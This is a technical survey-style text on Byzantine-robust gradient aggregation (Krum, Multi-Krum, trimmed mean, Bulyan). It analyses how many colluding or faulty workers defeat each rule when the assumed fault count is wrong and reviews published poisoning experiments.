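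The same argument works for any n and f̂ when f = f̂ + 2. The score of a faulty vector then includes at least n − 2f̂ − 3 honest neighbours, which is at least two exactly when honest workers are a majority. So with an honest majority, the original Krum resists capture by f̂ + 2 faulty workers, one more than the proofs about Krum* cover. With 20 workers, no faulty minority can capture a server set to f̂ = 7 or f̂ = 8.

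Part of this extra tolerance comes from the one additional distance that the original Krum leaves out of each score. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) describes this as a safety margin. Krum* lacks this margin, so f̂ + 2 colluders, or five in the example, are enough to control its selection.

### The attack depends on squared distances

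Chen and colleagues write the Krum score as a sum of distances rather than squared distances. With that score, the six colluders in the example fail, because each honest vector scores 10 + 150 = 160 and the vector at 10 scores 14 · 10 + 140 = 280. Moving a vector a distance y from the honest vectors towards the far ones reduces its score by y for the one far vector that counts, but adds y for each of the 14 honest vectors.

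No minority of faulty workers can take over the selection in the plain-distance version, whatever permitted value f̂ has. Suppose that nine of 20 workers are faulty, f̂ is 3 and all honest vectors are 0. The score of a faulty vector at distance r from them includes at least seven honest neighbours, which add at least 7r. An honest vector's score has to include only five faulty vectors. By the triangle inequality, each of these is at most r farther from the honest vector than from the faulty vector it is compared with. Together they therefore raise the honest vector's score by at most 5r relative to the faulty vector's, so the honest vector has the lower score and is selected.

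The 2017 rule squares the distances, and so do later descriptions such as the one in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026). The formulas with and without squares look almost the same, but when the distances are squared, a single very large one can outweigh many small ones.

### Identical vectors win once they are a majority

Another construction needs no far vectors to support a separate winner. All f faulty workers send the same vector at distance R from the honest ones. For n = 20, with all honest vectors equal, the scores are:

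| Faulty workers | Honest score | Faulty score | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (8 − f̂)R² | (10 − f̂)R² | an honest vector |
| 10 | (9 − f̂)R² | (9 − f̂)R² | the lowest identification number |
| 11 | (10 − f̂)R² | (8 − f̂)R² | a faulty vector |

A vector in the larger group has more identical copies, so its score includes fewer long distances. Changing f̂ adds or removes the same number of long distances for both groups, so the order of the scores is the same for every permitted setting from 0 to 8. The impossibility proof above shows that no other rule could guarantee a good output with 11 faulty workers either.

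Setting f̂ above the permitted range can let a faulty minority take over the selection. With f̂ = 10, each score would count only eight neighbours, so nine identical faulty vectors would all score zero, while 11 honest vectors that differed from one another would not. An operator who chose f̂ = 10 as a precaution would thus let nine colluders win, even though that is fewer than the ten faulty workers the setting assumes.

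*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) uses identical vectors in an attack by Sybil clients, which are fake participants controlled by one attacker. The attacker adds random noise to each crafted model, which moves it far from the honest ones. Making all the Sybil models identical reduces the distances between them to zero, which according to the paper ensures that Krum selects one of them. That claim is too strong when Sybil clients are a minority. In the earlier seven-worker example, Krum selected neither of the two identical values of 100, because each one's score also had to include distances to honest neighbours.

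How far a minority of identical vectors can stray depends on the noise in the honest ones. Suppose the honest vectors have independent errors with expected squared length v, and the model has so many parameters that squared distances lie close to their expected values. Two honest vectors are then at squared distance 2v. A faulty vector at distance r from the true gradient is at squared distance v + r² from each honest vector. Compared with an honest score, the score of a faulty copy contains n − 2f more of these mixed distances, while the honest score contains n − f − 1 distances of 2v that the faulty one lacks. For f > f̂, the faulty copies win if

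(n − 2f)(v + r²) < 2(n − f − 1)v, or r² < v · (n − 2)/(n − 2f).

With 20 workers, six colluders who all send the same vector can place it up to 1.5√v from the true gradient, where √v is the typical honest error. Nine can place it up to 3√v away, and ten can place it at any distance. These limits don't depend on f̂ either. Six colluders are therefore much weaker when they all send the same vector than when they split between sending far vectors and the average.

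### Multi-Krum and the number of vectors it averages

Multi-Krum can fail for a simpler reason, since it has to include a faulty vector whenever m exceeds the number of honest workers.

With n = 20 and f̂ = 3, the common choice m = n − f̂ means that Multi-Krum averages 17 vectors. If four workers are faulty, only 16 are honest, so at least one of the selected vectors must be faulty. Suppose the honest workers send 0 and the faulty ones send R. Multi-Krum selects the sixteen 0s and one R, and outputs R/17, which the faulty workers can make as large as they like by increasing R. They don't need to know the honest vectors or coordinate with each other, since four unrelated large errors have the same effect.

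This failure requires more faulty workers when m is smaller: five for m = 16 and six for m = 15. Reducing m below 15 doesn't raise the number further, because six colluders can use the barycentre construction. The vector at the average then has the lowest score, so it enters the Multi-Krum average for every m, and a smaller m gives it more weight. In the example with 10 and 150, the output is 2 for m = 5 and 10 for m = 1.

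The following table compares the rules. The general formulas apply while they give fewer than n/2 faulty workers.

| Rule | Fewest faulty workers that achieve capture | n = 20, f̂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f̂ | f̂ + 1 | 4 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f̂ − 1 | f̂ + 2 | 5 |
| Multi-Krum, m ≤ n − f̂ − 2 | f̂ + 3 | 6 |
| Krum | f̂ + 3 | 6 |
| Krum* | f̂ + 2 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | f̂ + 1 | 4 |

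The Multi-Krum rows use the original scores. The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately, removing the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values and averaging the rest. Chen and colleagues use the trimmed mean to prove that a rule robust to f̂ faults can have unbounded error with any larger number. The theorem does not apply to every such rule, and Krum still tolerates f̂ + 1 and f̂ + 2 faults.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use m = n − f̂ − 2, the largest value that keeps Krum's full margin. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* uses the same value and notes that m can in principle be anything from 1 to n. At m = n, Multi-Krum is plain averaging, and one faulty worker is enough to make it fail, in agreement with the counting argument.

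Speed is the main reason to prefer a large m. The *Supplementary proofs* published with AGGREGATHOR recommend the largest m that their theorem allows, again n − f̂ − 2, because the error of training without faults shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. By that measure, raising m from 15 to 17 reduces the error by only about 6 per cent, and it makes the rule fail at four faults rather than six.

The Multi-Krum experiment in the 2017 paper used m = n − f, the exact number of honest workers. In a published review, a NeurIPS reviewer objected that this "seems like a strongly omniscient choice". An operator who knows f can safely average n − f vectors, but one who only has an estimate takes a larger risk. Bareilles and colleagues' result that m = n − f gives the smallest upper bound on κ* also assumes that the setting is correct, so the value of m with the best bound is the first to fail when f̂ is too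 low.

Even with a correct setting, averaging n − f vectors lets faulty workers push out honest ones. Bareilles and colleagues construct an input that, for n = 20 and f = 3, has three honest vectors at −1, fourteen at 0 and three faulty vectors just below 1. The faulty vectors are slightly closer to the group at 0 than the honest vectors at −1 are, so Multi-Krum selects the faulty ones instead. It outputs almost 3/17, while the honest mean is −3/17, so the update points the wrong way. This isn't capture, though, because the faulty workers would lose their places to the honest vectors at −1 if they moved beyond 1.

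### Independent faults and faults with a common cause

The constructions against Krum itself rely on faulty workers coordinating. If they instead send large, independent random vectors, Krum can select an honest vector even when most workers are faulty.

Suppose 12 of 20 workers are faulty and f̂ = 3. For simplicity, let the true gradient be zero. Honest vectors have an expected squared length of 1. The faulty ones are random noise centred on zero, with an expected squared length of 100. In a model with very many parameters, two independent random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is close to the sum of their squared lengths. The squared distance is therefore about 2 between two honest vectors, 101 between an honest and a faulty one, and 200 between two faulty ones.

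| What the 12 faulty workers send | Honest score | Faulty score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 7 · 2 + 8 · 101 = 822 | 8 · 101 + 7 · 200 = 2,208 |
| One shared random vector | 7 · 2 + 8 · 101 = 822 | 11 · 0 + 4 · 101 = 404 |

Both rows have the same number of faulty workers, with vectors of the same length. When the faulty workers share one vector, they form a cluster, and Krum selects that vector. Independent noise vectors lie even farther from one another than from the honest vectors, so the faulty majority never forms a cluster. By the same calculation, a single honest worker among 19 independently faulty ones would score about 1,515, against 2,901 for the faulty workers, and Krum would select the honest worker.

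Faulty vectors can win the selection without being exact copies of one another. If each is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, they win in this example once the shared part accounts for more than about 81 per cent of their squared length.

The noise also has to be large. If it is weaker than the noise in the honest gradients, the faulty vectors lie closest to the centre, and Krum selects one of them. The calculation also fails when there are few parameters, because a few random vectors can then easily land close together. Independence between the faulty vectors doesn't protect Multi-Krum, which has to average at least nine of them when m = 17 and only eight workers are honest.

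Random noise is therefore an easy test of a tolerance limit. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) lists Gaussian workers, which send random values drawn from a bell curve, among the faults that Krum withstands. This doesn't show that Krum would withstand the same number of colluding workers.

The mean of the noise also matters. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) describes Gaussian attacks with a mean of either 0 or −100 million and a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 200. When the mean is −100 million, it accounts for almost all of each vector's length, so the faulty workers send nearly identical vectors even though each draws its own noise. The paper shows results for 20, 22 and 24 faulty workers out of 50, and reports that Krum hardly converged. Since none of these counts is a majority, the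 experiment doesn't test the cases in the table above.

Accidental faults can produce identical vectors. For example, machines running the same faulty software version may all return the same constant or the same outdated vector. If a bug instead distorts each worker's own noisy gradient, the resulting vectors keep some independent noise, and the bug's effect depends on how similar they are.

A network failure can have the same effect in the 2017 model, where the server replaces every missing vector with zero. If 11 of 20 workers lose their connection, the server fills in eleven zero vectors, Krum outputs zero, and the parameters stop changing. If six workers are offline, the formula for identical vectors still applies, with r equal to the length of the true gradient. Krum then outputs zero whenever the gradient is shorter than about 1.5 times the typical error of an honest estimate.

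An estimate of f that assumes independent failures can therefore be misleading. If each of 20 machines fails independently 5 per cent of the time, one failure per round is typical and six at once are very rare. But if 11 of them share a network switch, a failure of that switch makes a majority of the machines faulty.

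## Controlled experiments: training with the number of faults set wrongly

A rule's worst case in a single round doesn't determine how a model turns out after hundreds of rounds, because faulty workers may not send the worst possible vectors and later rounds can repair some of the damage. Training runs measure the combined effect. In the most direct experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the number of faulty workers at four out of 16 and varied f̂, the number the server assumed. Their server used the trimmed mean rather than Krum. Compared with setting f̂ to 4, setting it to 3 lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while setting it to 7 lowered accuracy by 2 to 11.

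Experiments with more faulty workers than Krum is set to tolerate are rarer and smaller. In one, two attackers ruined training with a trimmed mean set to tolerate one, but did little harm to Krum with the same setting.

### Predictions for settings that are too low or too high

For each parameter, the trimmed mean deletes the f̂ smallest and the f̂ largest values and averages the n − 2f̂ that remain. At f̂ = 0 this is the plain average. With 16 workers and f̂ = 7, only the two middle values remain, and their average is the median.

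A trimmed mean set below f can have unbounded error in a single round, and Chen and colleagues prove that training can also diverge. For any f̂ < f < n/2, they construct honest loss functions and an attack that make the average squared gradient and the loss grow without limit, from any starting point and with any constant step size. The loss functions are otherwise easy to train on, since they are smooth, the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds G², and they satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

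For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, four of 16 workers are faulty, f̂ is 3, and all four faulty workers send a large value R. The server deletes three copies of R and the three smallest honest values. It then averages the remaining R with nine honest values, which shifts the average by about R/10. The faulty workers can choose a larger R in every round, so nothing limits how far the model moves.

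The theorem is an existence result about one robust rule, so it doesn't apply to the original Krum, which still tolerates slightly more than f̂ faulty workers.

If f̂ is at least f, the error stays bounded, but the bound grows with f̂. Chen and colleagues prove that when f workers are faulty, any rule robust to f̂ faults has a κ of at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

For n = 16 and f = 4, this is 0.5 at f̂ = 4 and 1.4 at f̂ = 7.

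The corresponding proof for training doesn't need an attack. Suppose f̂ honest workers have one loss function, all the other workers, including the faulty ones, have another, and every worker follows the protocol. The server then receives n − f̂ identical vectors and f̂ that differ from them. Since those f̂ could all come from faulty workers, a rule that tolerates f̂ faults must output the vector sent by the other n − f̂ workers. It therefore ignores f̂ honest workers in every round. With a workable step size, training settles at a model where the squared length of the average honest gradient is G² · f̂/(n − f − f̂), even though the ignored workers' data would have moved the model further.

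For Krum, which they define with the neighbour count of Krum*, Chen and colleagues prove the upper bound

κ ≤ 6(n − f) / (n − f − f̂).

With 16 workers, four of them faulty, the bound is 6 · 12/8 = 9 at f̂ = 4 and 6 · 12/5 = 14.4 at f̂ = 7. With no faulty workers, it is about 10.7 at f̂ = 7 and still 6 at f̂ = 0, because a single selected vector can be far from the average even when all workers are honest. Their definition sums plain distances, but the overlap argument for Krum* gives the same bound for squared distances. The selected vector's n − f̂ nearest vectors and the n − f honest vectors share at least n − f − f̂ members, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

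Adding nearest-neighbour mixing to Krum gives an upper bound of 84f̂/(n − f − f̂), which matches the lower bound except for the factor of 84, so no rule can improve on this dependence on f̂ by more than a constant factor. The constant matters more in small systems. With 16 workers and f = f̂ = 4, the bound is 42 with mixing and 9 for Krum alone. Mixing lowers the bound only when there are more than 14f̂ honest workers.

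### An image classifier with four faulty workers

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions with ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images equally among 16 workers and controlled heterogeneity with a parameter α. At α = 0.1, a typical worker holds images from only a few classes, while at α = 10 every worker holds a fairly even mix of classes. In the most heterogeneous of the three cases, training lasted 800 rounds with 49 local steps per round. In the other two, it lasted 400 rounds with 98 local steps per round, so the total number of local steps was the same.

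Each faulty worker uploaded random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The faulty workers did not coordinate or use the honest vectors. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model in per cent.

| f̂ | No faults, α = 0.1 | No faults, α = 1 | No faults, α = 10 | Four faults, α = 0.1 | Four faults, α = 1 | Four faults, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
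| 1 | 62.3 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

With four faulty workers, setting f̂ from 0 to 2 gives accuracy little or no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy is between 11 and 26 per cent at f̂ = 3, and between 55 and 76 per cent at f̂ = 4. Most of the loss therefore comes from setting f̂ one too low.

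As f̂ falls, the amount of noise that gets through grows more gradually than this suggests. Honest values for a parameter lie close together compared with the noise, so each noise value is about equally likely to fall above or below nearly all of them. At f̂ = 3, noise survives the trimming only if all four noise values lie on the same side, which happens for about one parameter in eight. At f̂ = 2 some noise survives in about five parameters out of eight, and at f̂ = 1 it survives in all of them. Even at f̂ = 3, noise in a different eighth of the parameters each round was evidently enough to prevent most of the learning.

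The same four workers could have done more damage by coordinating. If all of them had sent one large value, a copy would have survived in every parameter at f̂ = 3. The trimmed mean has no margin beyond its setting, so crude noise was enough to cause the collapse in the table. *SWB-DM*, a 2026 paper on training with client sampling, reports a similarly abrupt failure of Bulyan, a rule that selects vectors with Krum and then trims each parameter. Bulyan's accuracy there falls straight to 10 per cent once the condition behind its guarantee fails.

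Krum would have withstood this attack at any setting, even f̂ = 0, because large independent noise vectors don't form a cluster. The sharp drop at f̂ = 3 is therefore evidence about the trimmed mean, not Krum. It does apply to Multi-Krum with m = n − f̂, which at f̂ = 3 would average 13 vectors when only 12 workers are honest.

### The cost of setting f̂ too high

Overestimating f also lowered accuracy in this experiment, and the size of the drop depended on heterogeneity. With no faulty workers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 65.6 to 43.4 per cent at α = 0.1, but only from 80.2 to 77.9 per cent at α = 10.

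The trimmed mean loses accuracy in this way because it can't distinguish a faulty value from an unusual honest one. Suppose all 16 workers are honest, and 12 send 0 while four send 1, perhaps because only those four hold pictures of ships. At f̂ = 4, the server deletes the four 1s and outputs 0, although the honest mean is 0.25. If this happens in every round, the model learns little about ships. When every worker holds a similar mix of classes, the deleted values resemble the ones that remain, so deleting them does little harm.

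*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) analyses this cost, the error that robust rules introduce when no workers are faulty. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a rule that tolerates f̂ faults must have a κ of at least f̂/(n − f̂) even then, and the trimmed mean attains this minimum. The example with four 1s is a worst case. Its squared error is 1/16 and its spread is 3/16, so the ratio is 1/3, which equals 4/(16 − 4). Yang and colleagues considered one gradient step per round, and Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to several local steps and to any number of faults up to f̂.

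At α = 0.1, accuracy was higher with four faulty workers than with none for every f̂ from 4 to 7, although the lower bound on κ is larger with four faults. The gap was widest at f̂ = 4, with 54.6 per cent against 48.5, and almost disappeared at f̂ = 7. This is probably because some of the deleted values were noise. At f̂ = 4, the server deletes eight values per parameter in both cases. With four noisy workers, it deletes the noise and four honest values, so it keeps eight of 12 honest values. Without them, it keeps eight of 16. The bounds describe the worst attack, and random noise is a weak attack once f̂ is high enough. The table gives one accuracy for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

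An operator can use the table to roughly compare the two risks. Suppose the choice is between f̂ = 0 and f̂ = 4, and either no workers or four noisy ones will be faulty. At α = 0.1, choosing 4 lowers accuracy by 17.1 points if there are no faults and raises it by 44.6 if there are four, so it gives better accuracy on average if the probability of the four faults is above 28 per cent. At α = 1 and α = 10, the break-even probability is only about 3 per cent. When workers hold similar data, protection loses so little accuracy that it is worth having even if faults are unlikely, but in the most heterogeneous case an operator needs a real reason to expect them.

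Some authors recommend the largest possible setting when f is unknown. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared setting f to its true value with setting it to the largest whole number below n/2. Krum and the trimmed mean performed poorly under some attacks. Wang and colleagues' own rule, which averages only the vectors within a certain distance of its current estimate, reached about the same accuracy with either setting. The largest setting may therefore be a reasonable default for their rule but not for Krum.

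Wang and colleagues also warn that setting f̂ below f can make training diverge, because the server may then treat at least f − f̂ faulty vectors as normal. They base this on counting the faulty vectors and didn't train with such a setting. The same argument applies to Multi-Krum when it averages n − f̂ vectors, but not to Krum, which outputs only one vector and can still choose an honest one.

### Krum with two attackers and a setting of one

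In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested Krum and the trimmed mean in the same experiment. They trained a small network to predict how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails. The data came from a NASA simulator, and each client represented an operator with its own fleet. Half the clients had engines that fail in one way, and the other half had engines that fail in two ways. All clients took part in each of the 50 rounds.

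Krum was set to expect one faulty client (f̂ = 1). The trimmed mean was also built for one, since it deleted one value at each end. Each attacker multiplied its honest update by −10 before sending it. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error in cycles, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. The harder data add six different operating conditions.

| Clients and data | Attackers | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
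|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 clients | 0 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| 6 clients | 1 | 84.0 | 19.5 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| 6 clients | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 clients | 0 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 4 clients | 1 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 clients | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| 4 clients, harder data | 0 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| 4 clients, harder data | 1 | 87.1 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
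| 4 clients, harder data | 2 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 31.6 |

With six clients, two attackers exceed the setting while most clients remain honest. The second attacker raised the trimmed mean's error from 19.5 to 84.0, the same as with no protection. Krum's error rose only from 19.2 to 20.6. Setting Krum to f̂ = 2, the true number, gave 20.8, so the wrong setting had no measurable cost. (Six clients are one too few for the 2017 proof to cover f̂ = 2.)

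Krum's result here follows from its scoring rule rather than luck. At n = 6 and f̂ = 1, each score uses the three nearest neighbours. Each of the four honest clients has three honest companions, so its score need not include an attacker. An attacker has only one fellow attacker, so its score must include the distances to at least two honest vectors, and these are large if its own vector is far from the honest ones. Krum therefore has a margin that the trimmed mean lacks, since even two perfectly coordinated attackers couldn't have got a distant vector selected.

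Reaching Krum's own capture point at f̂ = 1 would take four colluders, and at least nine clients to keep an honest majority. The colluders would also have to send distant vectors, with a partner's vector at the average. Mitra and colleagues' attackers did neither, so the experiment confirms that Krum tolerates one more fault than it was set for but doesn't test where it fails.

In the four-client runs, two attackers make an exact tie with the honest clients, and no rule can guarantee a good output in a tie. Krum still reached 24.0, almost the same as with one attacker. At n = 4 and f̂ = 1, each score is the squared distance to the single nearest vector, so Krum outputs one member of the closest pair. When the two attackers multiply their updates by −10, they also multiply the distance between them by ten, which usually leaves the two honest clients as the closest pair. It also helped that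 both honest clients held engines with the same single type of failure.

The attackers coordinate only the decision to attack, and each scales its own update, though Mitra and colleagues call the attack coordinated. If the attackers had sent identical vectors, which would have required only a shared file, the distance between those vectors would have been zero and Krum would have selected one of them in every round. The result at n = 4 is therefore weak evidence about a tie in which the faulty workers cooperate.

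Mitra and colleagues also report that multiplying by −2 instead of −10 makes no difference to Krum. They reason that scaling an update doesn't change its direction, but Krum compares distances, not directions. A more convincing explanation is that a lone attacker lies outside the closest pair with either multiplier, so Krum selects the same honest client.

Krum's error varied widely between the four-client runs, with a standard deviation of about ten cycles under attack. Mitra and colleagues suggest that Krum picked a scaled attacker in some of the runs with two attackers. With one attacker, four of the five runs ended near 19 cycles and one ended near 41. They attribute the 41-cycle result to Krum, which uses only one client's update, repeatedly selecting an honest client whose model fitted badly. This second explanation probably covers both cases, since the mean and standard deviation are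 nearly the same with one attacker as with two.

This dependence also increases error when nobody attacks. Krum's error was then 11 to 16 per cent higher than the plain average's, while the trimmed mean's was at most about 3 per cent higher. In Krum's first experiments, in 2017, training also lagged far behind plain averaging when all workers were honest. Krum thus tolerates more faults beyond f̂, but it also wastes more honest work at every setting.

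The engine results also favour every method, because Mitra and colleagues use the test data to choose the best round of each run and report that round. If Krum's model had deteriorated in later rounds, the table wouldn't show it. The collapses are more informative, because an error of 84 means that even the best of 50 rounds produced a useless model.

### Multi-Krum with six attackers and a setting of one

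Averaging several vectors removes most of this protection. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a model on handwritten digits from MNIST using Multi-Krum set for one faulty worker (f̂ = 1), when there were six. Each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit. Five sybils (fake clients under one attacker's control) held images of 1s labelled 7, and a sixth attacker sent a vector aimed directly at making the model read 1s as 7s. Multi-Krum discarded one of the 16 vectors and averaged the other 15, at least five of which came from attackers.

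Multi-Krum stopped the lone attacker, but the sybils overpowered the honest clients. The paper's results for plain averaging indicate how few sybils this takes. With ten honest clients, the model classified 36 per cent of 1s as 7s when there was one sybil and 96 per cent when there were two. Only one honest client held any 1s, so two sybils outweighed it, and Multi-Krum left five sybils in the average.

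In the run with two sybils and plain averaging, accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent. A targeted attack of this kind ruins one class and leaves the rest nearly intact, whereas the random noise in Chen and colleagues' experiment made the model useless. A test that reports only overall accuracy can therefore miss much of the harm from a targeted attack.

The sybils were loosely coordinated. They shared a goal and the same kind of mislabelled data, but each trained on its own random batches and sent an update of ordinary size. With f̂ = 1, six attackers could have moved the Multi-Krum average arbitrarily far by sending enormous vectors. They didn't need to, because Multi-Krum averaged m = n − f̂ updates, which included most of theirs anyway.

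Fung and colleagues then combined Multi-Krum with their own method, FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another. The combination stopped both attacks with f̂ still at 1. FoolsGold suppressed the sybils because their updates were similar, and Multi-Krum removed the single attacker, whose updates resembled no other client's. In effect, f̂ had to cover only the faults that FoolsGold couldn't catch.

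### Sweeps that raise f and f̂ together

Many experiments add attackers but raise the server's f̂ to match, so the number of attackers never exceeds the setting. In their main comparison, Fung and colleagues added up to nine sybils to ten honest clients and set f̂ to the exact number of sybils each time. Multi-Krum worked with up to 33 per cent sybils and failed above that. One reason they give for such failures is that an attacker can exceed the configured number, but that can't explain this one, since f̂ was always correct. Six sybils among 16 clients is above 33 per cent, yet it satisfies Krum's requirement of at least 2f̂ + 3 clients. Their other explanation fits better: honest clients with different digits lay farther apart than sybils with the same data, so Multi-Krum removed honest clients.

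Blanchard and colleagues had also set the number of faults correctly in their 2017 Multi-Krum run, where the server averaged exactly n − f vectors. Such runs test how well a rule works when the operator has guessed correctly, and the results can still be poor. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, Wang and colleagues increased the number of faulty workers from two to three and then four, and the accuracy of Krum* under an attack with small, carefully chosen deviations fell from 69 to 61 to 40 per cent. This gradual decline occurred with far fewer faults than the 12 that Krum* can tolerate in theory.

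## Experiments in which training fails although the threshold is respected

Training with Krum can fail even when the number of faulty workers is well below the configured limit. The proofs bound the distance between Krum's output and the honest vectors, but an output within that bound may leave the model unchanged or move it in the wrong direction. A single worker that sends nothing can stop training.

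### One silent worker

Suppose that n = 20, f̂ = 3, and one worker has lost its connection while the other 19 are honest. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the server counts the missing vector as zero, so Krum receives 19 noisy gradient estimates and one zero vector. Blanchard and colleagues don't examine this case, and the derivation here uses only the definition of the score.

Let g be the true gradient and v = dσ² the expected squared error of one honest estimate. In a model with very many parameters, squared distances are close to their expected values, so the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2v, and the squared distance between an honest vector and zero is about v + ‖g‖².

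Each score is the sum of 15 squared distances, so the zero vector scores 15(v + ‖g‖²). If ‖g‖² is less than v, the zero vector is the nearest neighbour of every honest vector, and each honest vector scores 14 · 2v + v + ‖g‖². The zero vector's score is therefore lower than theirs by 14(v − ‖g‖²). So Krum outputs zero whenever the gradient is shorter than √d·σ, the typical error of one honest estimate.

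For example, if v = 1 and the gradient has length 0.5, the zero vector scores 18.75 and the honest vectors score about 29.25, so Krum selects the zero vector. The parameters don't change, so the next round has the same gradient and almost certainly the same outcome. Training stays stuck until the worker reconnects or the honest workers reduce their noise. The plain average of the same 20 vectors would have made an update only 5 per cent too short on average, and the Multi-Krum update with m = 15 would have been about a fifteenth too short.

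In a single round, the zero vector estimates the gradient better than a typical honest vector does, since it lies 0.5 from the true gradient and the honest vector lies 1 away. But the errors of honest vectors point in different directions from round to round and largely cancel, while the zero vector has the same error every round.

The 2017 proof doesn't rule out this failure, because with these settings it applies only when the gradient is longer than about 8.1·√d·σ, and the silent worker succeeds only when the gradient is shorter than √d·σ. Larger batches postpone the problem. In the example, batches slightly more than four times as large would let training continue until the gradient, which shrinks near a minimum, fell below the new noise level.

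### A large error in one parameter

Deliberate attacks can use the same noise to do more than stop training. The distance between two vectors can be the same whether they differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in just one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) presents an attack that exploits this. All the faulty workers send the average of the honest vectors with one parameter changed as much as possible while ensuring that the rule still selects their vector.

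Krum's score gives an estimate of how far the faulty workers can shift the gradient. With n = 2f + 3, the smallest system that Krum allows, each score counts f + 1 neighbours. A faulty vector has f − 1 identical copies, so only two of its neighbours are honest. At distance r from the true gradient it scores 2(v + r²), while an honest vector scores 2(f + 1)v, where v = dσ², d is the number of parameters and σ is the standard deviation of each parameter's error. Krum therefore selects a faulty vector as long as r is less than √f · √d · σ, which matches the growth rate that El Mhamdi and colleagues give. With 18 faulty workers out of 39 and a million equally noisy parameters, the faulty workers can shift one parameter by about 4,200 times its usual error.

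In an experiment with 18 faulty workers out of 39, this attack reduced Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 33 per cent after 1,000 rounds. On MNIST, 27 faulty workers out of 57 attacked only during the first 50 rounds, and the model was still useless 950 rounds later. Krum also failed on MNIST with a smaller faulty share, nine workers out of 39, when the initial step size was 1. With an initial step size of 0.2, it withstood the attack but learned very slowly.

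El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as a remedy. It works in two steps:

1. Run Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, until n − 2f vectors have won.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

An extreme value in one parameter lies far from the median, so the second step discards it. This limits the expected error in each parameter to roughly the ordinary honest error, without the factor of √d. Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, which ensures that most of the selected vectors are honest and that at least three values remain to average. With 20 workers, it tolerates at most four faulty workers, half as many as Krum. In the runs with nine faulty workers out of 39, it performed as well as averaging only the honest vectors.

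El Mhamdi and colleagues also write that this requirement gives every run of Krum at least 2f + 3 vectors to choose from, but the last run has only 2f + 1, whatever n is. The limit on the error in each parameter still holds, because it requires only an honest majority among the selected vectors.

### A small shift in every parameter

Bulyan limits the error in each parameter separately, so all of them can be slightly wrong at once. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this. The faulty workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from their own data, without seeing the honest vectors, and all send the mean plus z standard deviations.

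The attackers choose z by counting how many honest workers they need for a majority. With 24 faulty workers out of 50, they need two. At z = 1.75, about two honest values probably lie further out than the faulty value, so the faulty value is the median.

Krum is easier to manipulate than the median. At z = 1, the squared distance from a faulty vector to each honest vector is 2v, the same as between two honest vectors, but its distance to an identical copy is zero. By this calculation, two colluders sending the same faulty vector are enough to get it selected, for any permitted f̂.

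Baruch and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the workers faulty and a shift of one standard deviation (z = 1). Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6 per cent. Krum's accuracy fell by 66 per cent, which must mean a relative loss, to about 20 per cent. Bulyan lost 52 per cent, a trimmed mean 45 per cent and the plain average 28 per cent. In a separate run, all workers shifted their parameters by one standard deviation and the server averaged them, and accuracy was 20.9 per cent. Krum therefore did about as badly with a fifth of the workers faulty as the average did with all of them faulty. Averaging reduces the shift to a fifth of its size, while Krum passes on the whole shift whenever it selects a faulty vector. With 5 per cent of the workers faulty, Krum still lost a third of its accuracy.

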